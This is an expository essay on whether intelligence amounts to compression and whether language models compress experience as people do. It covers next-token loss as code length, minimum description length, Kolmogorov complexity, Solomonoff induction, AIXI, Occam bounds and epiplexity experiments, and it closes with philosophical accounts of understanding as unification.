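# Is intelligence compression, and do language models compress experience as people do?

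## The claim and the terms it uses

The compression view of intelligence is the idea that being intelligent consists in reducing experience to a small model that still accounts for it. "Compression" is meant in the technical sense of using regularities in data to describe it in fewer bits than it takes to write the data out. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who wrote that "comprehension is compression", to Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of today's AI models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence.

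Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have turned this into a live dispute, because they learn by predicting text and prediction is closely tied to compression. Supporters and sceptics of these models can start from the same definition and go opposite ways. Sutskever's reasoning, as Queloz and Beckmann report it, is that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". The sceptic answers that language models do not compress in the sense that matters. In steps, the sceptical argument runs:

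1. Intelligence is the compression of experience into a small, coherent model.
2. Compressing experience in this way requires subtracting most of the correlations found in it.
3. People do this by insight (a sudden change in how they represent a problem, after which a simpler solution becomes available) and by pruning (removing stored detail that a simpler model does not need).
4. Large language models keep the correlations and pile them up.
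5. So language models are not intelligent, however useful they are.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) come close to the last two steps. They accept that the models have capability, meaning success at a task however it is achieved, but reserve "intelligence" for solving many problems with few ideas ("less is more").

### How the steps depend on each other

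The conclusion follows from steps 1, 2 and 4 alone. The claim about people matters because it keeps the definition in step 1 believable. If psychologists found that people also hold on to most of the correlations they meet, then by that definition people would not be intelligent either, and most readers would sooner give up the definition than accept that.

The steps can be separated in other ways too. Someone can agree that intelligence is compression and deny that language models merely accumulate correlations, which is roughly Sutskever's position. Someone else can grant that the models store an enormous number of correlations and see no flaw in that, because a good compressor of an enormous body of text should store a lot. The conclusion could also be true even if the definition is wrong, for example if the models fail on unfamiliar problems for reasons unrelated to description length.

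No single kind of study can settle the argument. Whether intelligence is compression is partly a philosophical question, though measurements across many models can show whether better compressors also do better on tests. Mathematics can show how much information a compressor has to discard, but only experiments on people can show what people do with experience. It is hard to tell from the outside whether language models store raw correlations or find the rules behind them, so researchers train models in artificial worlds whose rules they wrote. They also edit a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to remove memorised text, and check which abilities survive. The models' performance on new problems is direct evidence for or against the argument's conclusion.

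### Next-token training and code length

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at which one comes next. During training, software compares the guess with the token that really follows and computes a penalty, the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The software then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and goes on to more text, for trillions of tokens. If the true token had a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/8 it is 3 bits, and at 1/1,000 it is nearly 10. (Training software usually takes natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.)

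The same number is a code length, the number of bits needed to record something. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits because short codewords are scarce. There are only two binary strings of length one and four of length two, so a sensible code gives the short strings to likely events and the long ones to unlikely events. Grünwald calls this match between probabilities and code lengths the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

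Arithmetic coding turns the match into a working file compressor. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the piece that belongs to the token that occurs, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide. Naming a number inside it takes about 6 bits, the sum of the three tokens' separate code lengths (1 + 2 + 3). A receiver who has the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the coded text is at most 2 bits longer than the model's total loss on that text, however long the text is.

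Training a language model to predict also trains it to compress. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard training method as "a maximum-compression objective". This applies to the first and longest stage of training. Companies then tune their models towards responses that people prefer, and Conklin points out in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that this tuning changes which information is worth keeping.

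### The two-part description

The loss leaves out one part of the total bit count, as a biased coin can show. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 1,000 tosses give 900 heads. Writing the tosses as 0s and 1s takes 1,000 bits. A code built for a 90% coin uses 0.152 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, so the heads take about 137 bits, the tails about 332, and the full record about 469.

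But nobody can decode those 469 bits without knowing the bias. Grünwald uses a simple way to send it, which is to send the number of heads. That number can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so sending it takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The total is about 479 bits, still less than half of 1,000. A less precise figure for the bias would be enough, and sending it takes only about half of log₂ n bits plus a small constant, where n is the number of tosses. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 5 bits plus the constant.

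The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. The length of this description is L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D|M) is the length of the data once the model is known. A more elaborate model lengthens the first term and shortens the second.

For a language model, the training loss corresponds to L(D|M) alone. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats the loss as the code length but acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the bits for the model's parameters should count too. Those bits can far outnumber the bits for the compressed data. When Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the text shrank to 8.9% of its original size. At two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, and including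 it brings the total to 1,409% of the original size.

By that count Llama 2 compresses very poorly, but the count is unfair in two ways. One gigabyte is a tiny fraction of the text that such a model trains on, and storing every weight separately is a wasteful way to describe a model. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that storing weights this way can significantly overestimate the information in them, and they encode the training process that produced the weights instead. So "small" in step 1 has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure the model's size and which data to compare it with.

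### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression, such as a zip file, allows exact recovery of the data, while lossy compression discards detail for good. Conklin's example of lossy compression is a phone photo that takes about 25 megabytes as a raw bitmap and about 3 as a JPEG, with a difference that hardly anyone can see.

A two-part description is lossless as a whole, but the model alone is a lossy summary. For the coin, the summary is "heads 90% of the time", which leaves out the order of the tosses. Grünwald describes this as separating structure from accidental information.

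A finished language model is a summary of this sort. The loss measured a lossless code during training, but what a company keeps afterwards is the weights, without the corrections that would reproduce the training text. Conklin puts the raw text at tens of terabytes and the resulting model at gigabytes, and concludes that the model has to forget. If that is right, step 4 cannot be literally true of every correlation in the training data. It could still be true of far too many. (Conklin describes human memory in the same terms, with a few scenes kept in detail and the rest reduced to their general shape. As evidence for step 3 this is an analogy drawn from one person's recollections.)

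### Two meanings of "subtracting correlations"

Step 2 is ambiguous, and much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between its two meanings.

A learner can drop a real correlation because it is redundant. For example, ice-cream sales and sunburn rise and fall together. A model that already covers the weather, and how sales and sunburn each depend on it, predicts this correlation without a separate entry for it. Most descriptions of compression refer to this kind of removal. Krakauer and colleagues speak of eliminating redundancies, and Queloz and Beckmann observe that what becomes predictable need not be stored separately. Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. The table can be stored without loss as the heights, one quadratic curve, and the small differences between the recorded times and the curve.

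A learner can also drop a correlation because it is coincidental, meaning that it held only by chance in the data seen so far. Seven heads in ten tosses look like a bias. Stating that bias takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and using it to code the tosses takes another 8.8. The total is 12.3 bits, while writing the tosses out directly takes 10, so the shorter description ignores the bias. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the proportion is the same, but a description that includes the bias takes about 891 bits instead of 1,000.

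*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) proves that any sufficiently large database must contain arbitrary correlations of this kind, solely because of its size, and that the same correlations appear in randomly generated data. It concludes that most correlations are spurious. This appears to strongly support step 2, and the worry that a machine trained on the whole internet will learn many accidental correlations.

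It is weaker support than it looks, because a correlation can exist in the data without shortening the description. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has less than a one in a million chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. Someone who tries a million codes may well find one that saves 20 bits by luck, but identifying that code in the description adds 20 bits. A learner that counts all the bits needed to specify each rule it adopts is therefore fairly safe from mistaking coincidences for patterns.

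Ordinary language-model training does not explicitly penalise the length of the model's description, L(M), because the loss does not include it. This gives the sceptic real grounds to object. Training on each text only once is a partial safeguard, because the loss on each text is then computed with weights that have not yet adjusted to it, and a coincidence learned from earlier text will not lower that loss. This safeguard does not cover text that appears many times in the training data.

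The two meanings also call for different tests. Dropping a coincidental correlation improves a model's predictions on new data, so tests on new data can detect it. Dropping a redundant correlation may not change the predictions at all. For example, a program that stores the link between ice cream and sunburn may answer every familiar question the same way as one that derives the link from the weather. To tell them apart, researchers have to test them on unfamiliar questions or inspect their weights.

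### When a rule is worth keeping

The same arithmetic applies to both meanings. Suppose a rule takes 20 bits to state and saves 0.05 bits per observation. Over 1,000 observations it saves 50 bits, so keeping it shortens the description by 30 bits. Over 200 observations it saves only 10 bits, so keeping it lengthens the description by 10. In general, a rule that takes c bits to state and saves s bits per observation is worth keeping when the number of observations exceeds c/s, which is 400 here. For a redundant rule, s is close to zero once the other rules are in place, and for a coincidental rule, s is zero or negative on future data.

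*Hodology* (2020) makes the same comparison for two hypotheses that save about 2 and 16 bits per run of an experiment. The number of bits needed to state each hypothesis stays fixed while the savings grow with the number of runs, so with enough runs either one gives a shorter total description than the cruder alternative.

The right amount of pruning therefore depends on how much data the learner has. In Grünwald's account, the best model may become more complex as data come in, even though the principle is always to choose the shorter of two descriptions that fit equally well. If the true relation is an exponential curve and the learner can only use polynomials, the best choice for a small sample is a simple polynomial, and the best degree rises as the sample grows. Grünwald treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples and says it is not a belief that the world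 is simple.

Finzi and colleagues reach a similar result for learners with limited computing power. They define the "epiplexity" of data as the length of the program that gives the shortest two-part description of the data within a set running time. This measures how much structure such a learner can extract. Epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset, because more data let the learner pick out more intricate patterns, but it remains orders of magnitude smaller than the random part of the description. So step 2 holds in the sense that most of the information in a typical dataset does not belong in the model, although the amount that does belong there has no fixed limit.

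A fact about a small town, such as its mayor's name, might take 40 bits to store, come up once in a billion tokens and save 5 bits each time. In a trillion tokens it would come up about 1,000 times and save 5,000 bits. A person who gets through 100 million words in a lifetime has roughly one chance in ten of ever needing it, for an expected saving of half a bit, and does better to forget it. Both learners are following the same rule, which is to store a fact only if it is expected to save more bits than it takes up. A language model that holds vastly more correlations than any person could therefore be compressing its data correctly, so the number it holds is not evidence for step 5. But a model that stored ten thousand separate sums, when a short rule for addition would produce them all, would be wasting bits no matter how much text it was trained on.

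## What the mathematics of prediction proves about compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. If prediction and compression are the same ability, a good compressor must also contain a good predictor.

### From a compressor to a predictor

Feeding random bits to a compressor's decompressor turns the compressor into a predictor. If the code for a text is 12 bits long, random bits will begin with that code once in 4,096 tries on average, so the decompressor will produce the text about that often. This gives every text a probability, which is higher for texts with shorter codes. To predict the next token, the predictor takes all the texts that begin with the words so far and calculates what share of their total probability goes to each continuation. Its loss on a text is never more than the length of the text's code.

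Adding up all those texts would normally take far too long. Mazor and colleagues proved in October 2026 that it is feasible if the compressor is monotone. A monotone compressor preserves dictionary order, so when one text comes before another, its code does too. Texts with the same opening are next to each other in dictionary order, so the random strings that decode to them are also next to each other. Two binary searches find the ends of that block, and its width gives the probability of that opening. Arithmetic coding is monotone, so good next-token predictors and good monotone compressors are equivalent, apart from the 2 bits that arithmetic coding can add.

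Without monotonicity the equivalence fails, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. For example, a generator could stretch a random 100-bit seed into 1,000 bits that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. If a file contains those 1,000 bits followed by the seed, a compressor can store the seed alone, because the decompressor can regenerate the rest. A predictor that reads from left to right must predict the 1,000 bits before it reaches the seed, so it has a loss of about 1 bit on each of them. Mazor and colleagues prove that some compressor can shrink certain data to the theoretical minimum, while every feasible predictor has an excess loss on the same data that grows in proportion to its length.

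The equivalence therefore applies to language models, which predict text in order, but not to compression in general, because a system could compress some data perfectly and still predict them very badly.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. It is the limit of what any compressor could achieve. A million digits of π have very low complexity because a short program can compute them, even though a zip program finds no pattern in their order. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proves that predictive power is proportional to this algorithmic kind of compression, not to the statistical kind that zip programs perform. The paper also concludes that AI models can make further progress only in combination with symbolic methods, which goes beyond the proof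 because a theorem about code lengths doesn't establish which kinds of machine can reach them.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

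A related theorem of Chaitin's is even more restrictive. As Finzi and colleagues explain it, every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. On typical machines, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. For data more complex than that, nobody can prove that a description is the shortest possible, although anyone who finds a shorter one can show that it is shorter.

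### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict without first deciding which program is right, which is to use all of them. Treat every program as a predictor, give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and predict with the weighted sum:

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x)

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i assigns to the data x. The guarantee follows because the sum contains the term for program i, so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's loss on x is at most program i's loss plus ℓᵢ bits. If a 5,000-bit program predicts a trillion bits of data well, the mixture's total loss is at most 5,000 bits more than the program's. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that this needs no assumption about where the data come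 from, so it holds even if an adversary chose them.

A program's length plus its loss is a two-part description, L(M) + L(D|M), so the mixture does at least as well as the best two-part description. But the mixture, which is the theory's ideal predictor, is very different from the small, coherent model in step 1 of the sceptical argument. Although it gives more weight to short programs and less to those that predict badly, it keeps every program that the data have not ruled out completely, including enormously long ones.

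A learner usually loses little by choosing a single model. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls data compression "almost always the best strategy". It shows that choosing the shortest two-part description agrees with Bayesian reasoning that uses Solomonoff's weights, as long as the data look typical of what the chosen hypothesis would produce.

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce output. No computable predictor can offer the same guarantee, either. For any computable predictor of bits, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor rated less likely, so it incurs a loss of at least 1 bit at every step. A second predictor that runs the first and predicts the opposite bit incurs almost no loss on that sequence, and Ebtekar and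 colleagues note that it takes only about as long to run.

### AIXI and universal intelligence

Prediction alone does not tell an agent what to do, so Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a perfectly intelligent agent, adds actions and rewards. Each program in its mixture is a possible environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that match its history so far and gives shorter ones more weight, as Solomonoff did. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. It repeats the calculation after each new observation.

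Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI gets the highest possible score but, like Solomonoff's mixture, is uncomputable.

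V measures rewards, not bits, so the formula does not define intelligence as compression, though people often cite this theory to support that claim. Two agents with the same perfect predictor could get very different scores if one planned ahead and the other acted at random. Planning also takes a lot of computation, since 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps make 10 billion courses of action to compare. AIXI uses compression for its predictions and for the weights on the environments, but its planner is not a compressor.

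The measure, Υ, also ignores how an agent gets its rewards. An agent that looked up every move in a table would score as well as one that worked out the same moves from a few principles. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, Υ measures capability over a very wide range of tasks. So a sceptic who does not want to call useful but bloated systems intelligent cannot use Legg and Hutter's measure to support that view.

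The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, in effect a programming language, because complexity is measured relative to it. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, recounts Jan Leike's result that AIXI is optimal only if it uses the same machine as the measure, which makes claims about its performance "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, never makes clear what "simplicity" means. That is a little unfair, because the formula is exact once someone has chosen the machine, though the theory doesn't specify which machine to choose.

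### Why short hypotheses generalise

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that if a short hypothesis fits enough examples, it will probably do well on new ones. This result, now called the Occam bound, doesn't require an ideal agent.

Suppose that a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it still fits m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). At most 2^k hypotheses have descriptions of k bits or fewer, a fact that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls "scarcity". So the chance that any bad hypothesis of that length fits all the examples is less than 2^k · e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, the learner needs

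m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a 100-bit hypothesis, an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-thousand risk of being misled, that comes to about 7,600 examples. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis it comes to about 70,000.

The bound shows that short hypotheses which fit the data can be trusted to generalise, but it gives no reason to think that long ones will fail. So for step 5, even if language models were proven to be bad compressors, it would not follow from the bound that they must generalise badly.

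A model can have a short description even if it has many parameters. *Beyond the Black Box* reproduces a 2025 bound by Zakerinia and colleagues for a model that learns n tasks from m examples each. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the model's average errors on new cases and in training is at most √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2mn)), where L is the length in bits of a compressed encoding of everything the model uses for all the tasks. If the encoding takes a million bits and there are a billion examples in all, the gap is at most about 2 percentage points, regardless of the number of parameters. Tasks with shared structure allow a shorter encoding and so a tighter guarantee. Like the Occam bound, though, this guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the training examples, not to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

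### Simplicity in which language?

The proof of the Occam bound works for any list of 2^k hypotheses that someone writes down before seeing the data, even if the hypotheses are not simple in any ordinary sense.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, so that counting starts again from 0 after 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. The obvious rule, f(x) = x, gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the examples and gives 9. The first rule belongs to a family of 361 linear functions, and the second to a family of 361 cubics that share its x³ and x² terms. A learner who had picked the cubics in advance would have the same guarantee as one who had picked the linear functions. Of all the functions that fit the three examples, exactly as many send 0 to 9 as send 0 to 0.

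This is a case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all possible functions. Past experience cannot supply the missing preference, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each carry a function in their genes and survive a test only if that function gives the right answer. If the first population contained every function equally often, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

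Switching from one programming language to another changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 10,000 bits is negligible for a gigabyte of text, but when comparing two 50-bit hypotheses, the choice of language can determine which one counts as simpler.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and measuring descriptions relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. For a person who has a copy of *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are a complete description of the play. They prove that when a version of Solomonoff's mixture has access to all this information, a rival predictor can do much better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. This settles the choice of language for anyone who already has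 useful information. Why the original information was useful is a question about the world, and they suggest that in the chemistry from which life began, simple circuits formed more often than complicated ones.

Philosophers of science reach similar conclusions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) holds that no-free-lunch results rule out any absolute justification for preferring simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers whether simpler models do better because the world happens to generate data with the relevant kind of simplicity. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* holds that the Occam results are a practical basis for designing algorithms and should never have had to justify the razor. On any of these readings, compression works because the learner's language matches its surroundings, and the mathematics does not provide that match.

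### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks length is the wrong basis for choosing a hypothesis, because it depends on how someone writes the hypothesis, while generalisation depends on what the hypothesis permits. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a forum post, makes the same criticism of Solomonoff's method. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) proposes choosing the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting what the learner knows. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of statements in the language that are compatible with it, meaning that they contain it.

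In one constructed example, two hypotheses fit the known cases equally well. One is the single symbol z, and the other is the symbols j and k together. Of the language's six full statements, two contain z and four contain both j and k. The shortest hypothesis is z, but the weakest, meaning the one that leaves the most open, is the pair. Bennett proves by counting that weakness is the better guide. A hypothesis that leaves more open is correct for more of the possible wider tasks, so if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases is the most likely to be correct.

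Bennett also ran a small experiment with tables of binary addition and multiplication, each with 16 entries of 8 bits. Bennett gave a program some of the entries. The program found the weakest and the shortest logical formulas that fitted them, then used each formula to fill in a missing bit throughout the table. After 14 addition entries, the weakest formula completed the whole table correctly in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. After only 6 addition entries, the rates were nearly equal (11% and 10%).

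None of this contradicts the Occam bound, which does not imply that the shortest hypothesis is the best choice. The bound is also useless at this scale. For a 20-bit formula and a 5% risk of being misled, it guarantees no accuracy until there are about 17 examples.

Bennett's argument is vulnerable because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning is impossible if all functions are equally likely. Their result does not refute Bennett's theorem, because a task in Bennett's sense can allow several right answers, whereas a function allows only one. But learning does work in the actual world, so functions there are not all equally likely, and it is hard to see why tasks would be. Bennett concedes that another rule could beat weakness on a selected set of tasks. If the tasks in the actual world are such a set, the theorem does not show which rule is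 best for them.

In the 2024 paper, Bennett accepts that short hypotheses tend to generalise, but attributes this to a common cause. Natural selection favours versatility, so a creature with a limited vocabulary will come to have short expressions for the weak constraints it uses everywhere. Shortness would then correlate with good generalisation without causing it. If that is right, compression is only a symptom of intelligence and step 1 is wrong to equate the two, although measuring compression could still be a good way to detect intelligence.

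### Does compressing text require a model of the world?

Sutskever tries to argue from compression to understanding without this apparatus. In 2019 he gave the example of a murder mystery that is about to name the culprit. He argued that a model that can predict the name must have inferred it from the evidence. In 2023 he argued more generally that text is a projection of the world. People's circumstances, motives and actions leave traces in what they write, so on his account a network that predicts text well enough has to learn about them. He also used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that a good compressor given two bodies of data together will exploit whatever they have in common. The joint code is then shorter than the two separate codes combined, and the saving measures their shared structure.

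The argument is sound as a claim about the limit. If a hidden fact affects the text and a reader can infer it, then a model that fails to infer it needs extra bits to encode the text, and its loss is not the lowest possible. But a model can predict text very well without inferring the fact. In a detective novel with eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit takes 3 bits. Encoding the whole novel, at 130,000 tokens and 3 bits per token, takes 390,000. A model that never solves the mystery could come within a thousandth of one per cent of the best possible code length for that book. A low average loss therefore does not prove that a model has inferred any particular hidden fact.

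Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that all change at once, each by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. They ran an automaton called rule 30 for four steps from a random row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a language model to predict the resulting row from the remaining starting cells. The model's loss fell to the theoretical minimum, which it could reach only by inferring the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen. The program that generated the data did no such inference. But the computation needed to reach the minimum grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, apparently because the model was trying every possible combination of them.

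The results of an easier version of the task were more favorable to Sutskever's claim. Models were trained on sequences of eight symbols, along with a partly blanked-out table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. So training for prediction can teach a model reasoning that the author of the data never carried out, at least when there is a method that takes little computation.

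### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Both experiments come from the work on epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The measure addresses an oddity in the classical theory. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess through self-play, starting with only the rules and a short learning algorithm. A short program can therefore generate its trained weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. By that standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though its weights fill megabytes.

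When computation is limited, data sources that are equally simple to describe can differ enormously in how much there is to learn from them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps, using three different rules that can each be written in 8 bits. Rule 15 makes repeating patterns, which the models learned quickly while storing little information. The models made no progress on rule 30, because its outcome was effectively random given their limited computation. Rule 54 makes structures that move and collide, and on this rule the loss kept falling slowly as the models stored much more information.

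Another experiment with rule 54 bears on whether an intelligent model should be small. It compared models that had to give the final state in one go with models that could write out the steps in between. On small computing budgets, the one-go models did better, and they grew more elaborate as the budget rose, presumably because they were learning regularities about which structures appear and what happens when they meet. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the best description became much shorter, probably because these models had learned the rule itself and now had enough computation to run it.

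A small law is thus useful only to someone with enough computing power to work out its consequences. For everyone else, the best model may be a large collection of higher-level regularities, even when the underlying law is simple. People are in this position with almost everything; nobody predicts a friend's behaviour from particle physics, for example. The sceptic's view of intelligence as the discovery of a few compact principles fits the learner with more computing power. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden simplification as unusual, and expect that with natural data and realistic computing limits, more computation will normally reveal more structure.

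They also found that a model that compresses its data less well can learn more from the same information. They trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the final position first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game got there. Those models ended with a higher loss but more structure in their weights. After further training on new tasks, they matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

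Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner has picked up, not whether that structure will be useful, as Finzi and colleagues stress. It still gives some idea of why text has worked so well as training data. In their estimates, ordinary web text had the most structure per token, followed by chess and then by a set of small computer-generated images, in which more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. These estimates come from models with at most 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

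### The savant regime

The theorems about Solomonoff's mixture do not account for running time. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) argue that time is the most important thing for a theory of intelligence to include.

Some tasks have a reliable way to check an answer, such as finding a proof that a proof checker will accept. A solver can be accurate on these tasks without learning anything, because it can try every candidate until one passes. Leonid Levin and Solomonoff showed how to do this as efficiently as possible. Their universal search takes roughly 2^ℓ × T to solve a problem that a specialised program of ℓ bits would solve in time T. For a 50-bit program, theslowdown is a factor of about 10^15.

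Learning helps by shortening the program. If the solver has learned useful building blocks from experience and the same method now takes only 20 bits to specify, the slowdown drops to about a million, making the solver about a billion times faster. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution, so with 30 shared bits the greatest possible speed-up is 2^30.

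A system that faces no penalty for taking time therefore has no need to learn. Achille and Soatto warn that as models and computing budgets grow, benchmark scores could keep rising while the systems rely more on exhaustive search and less on insight. They call such systems "savants", and Soatto calls this the "savant regime" in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation, and training models to keep their reasoning short.

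The warning concerns a limit that blind search cannot approach in practice. Trying every 100-bit program at a billion attempts a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. The theorem therefore implies that a model that solves a hard problem in an afternoon must already have had relevant information. This supports the models' defenders only to a limited extent, because the theorem treats all shared information alike. If a model copies a solution from its training data, the solution shares all its information with that data, and the speed-up is the largest.

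Achille and Soatto recommend that a learner meant to solve new problems keep as much information about its training examples as it can, because a fact irrelevant to the training task may be what a later problem needs. This reverses the usual advice from classical learning theory, which is to keep as little as possible. Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so learning from a very simple world could give little speed-up. If they are right, subtracting most of the correlations in experience, as step 2 requires, could make a learner slower at the unfamiliar problems on which the sceptic wants to judge it.

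## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding is compression

A theorem about code lengths can show what a good compressor can predict, but not that compressing something amounts to understanding it. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether compression is understanding, not whether it is intelligence. Their discussion still bears on step 1 of the sceptical argument, because few people would call someone intelligent if that person compressed experience superbly but understood none of it.

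### Theories as short programs

In *The Limits of Reason*, Chaitin (2006) argues that "comprehension is compression", an idea he takes from Gottfried Leibniz. Leibniz pointed out in 1686 that if a law can be as complicated as we like, some law will fit any set of facts, however irregular. So a law explains the facts only if it is simpler than they are. In Chaitin's version, a theory is a computer program that calculates the observations. A program as long as the data is useless, because even random data has one that simply prints it. A shorter program is a useful theory, and the shorter it is, the better we understand the data.

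In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*, Chaitin (2002) counts only the program's length. He deliberately ignores running time, even if it is "totally astronomical", because including it would destroy an elegant theory. By this standard, someone whose short program needed a billion years to predict tomorrow's weather would understand the weather perfectly. Chaitin also concedes that the emphasis on simplicity may reveal more about people than about the universe.

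The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that this measure of complexity is highest for random sequences, even though a few statistics can describe them concisely. Someone who knows that a record of 1,000 tosses came from a fair coin can't shorten the record, yet there is nothing more to understand about it. A two-part description with "a fair coin" as its model is also no shorter than the raw record, so understanding can't simply be the number of bits saved.

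### Explanation as unification

Philosophers of science reached a similar idea without information theory. Carl Hempel influentially argued that we understand an event when we can deduce it from laws and circumstances, and so could have expected it. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) objected that a barometer lets us expect a storm without helping us understand why it happens.

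Friedman's alternative starts from the theory that gases consist of moving molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. If this theory yielded only the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, it would replace one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield the rate at which gases diffuse, their heat capacities, the orbits of the planets and the fall of objects near the Earth. Friedman concluded that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that we have to accept without explanation.

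It is hard to say what counts as one fact. Joining four laws with "and" turns them into a single sentence, but nobody understands more by doing so. Friedman proposed counting only laws that we could have separate grounds for accepting, but admitted he had nothing "very illuminating to say" about when grounds are separate. Counting bits avoids this problem because joining the laws with "and" doesn't make them shorter, but the count depends on the language chosen to express them.

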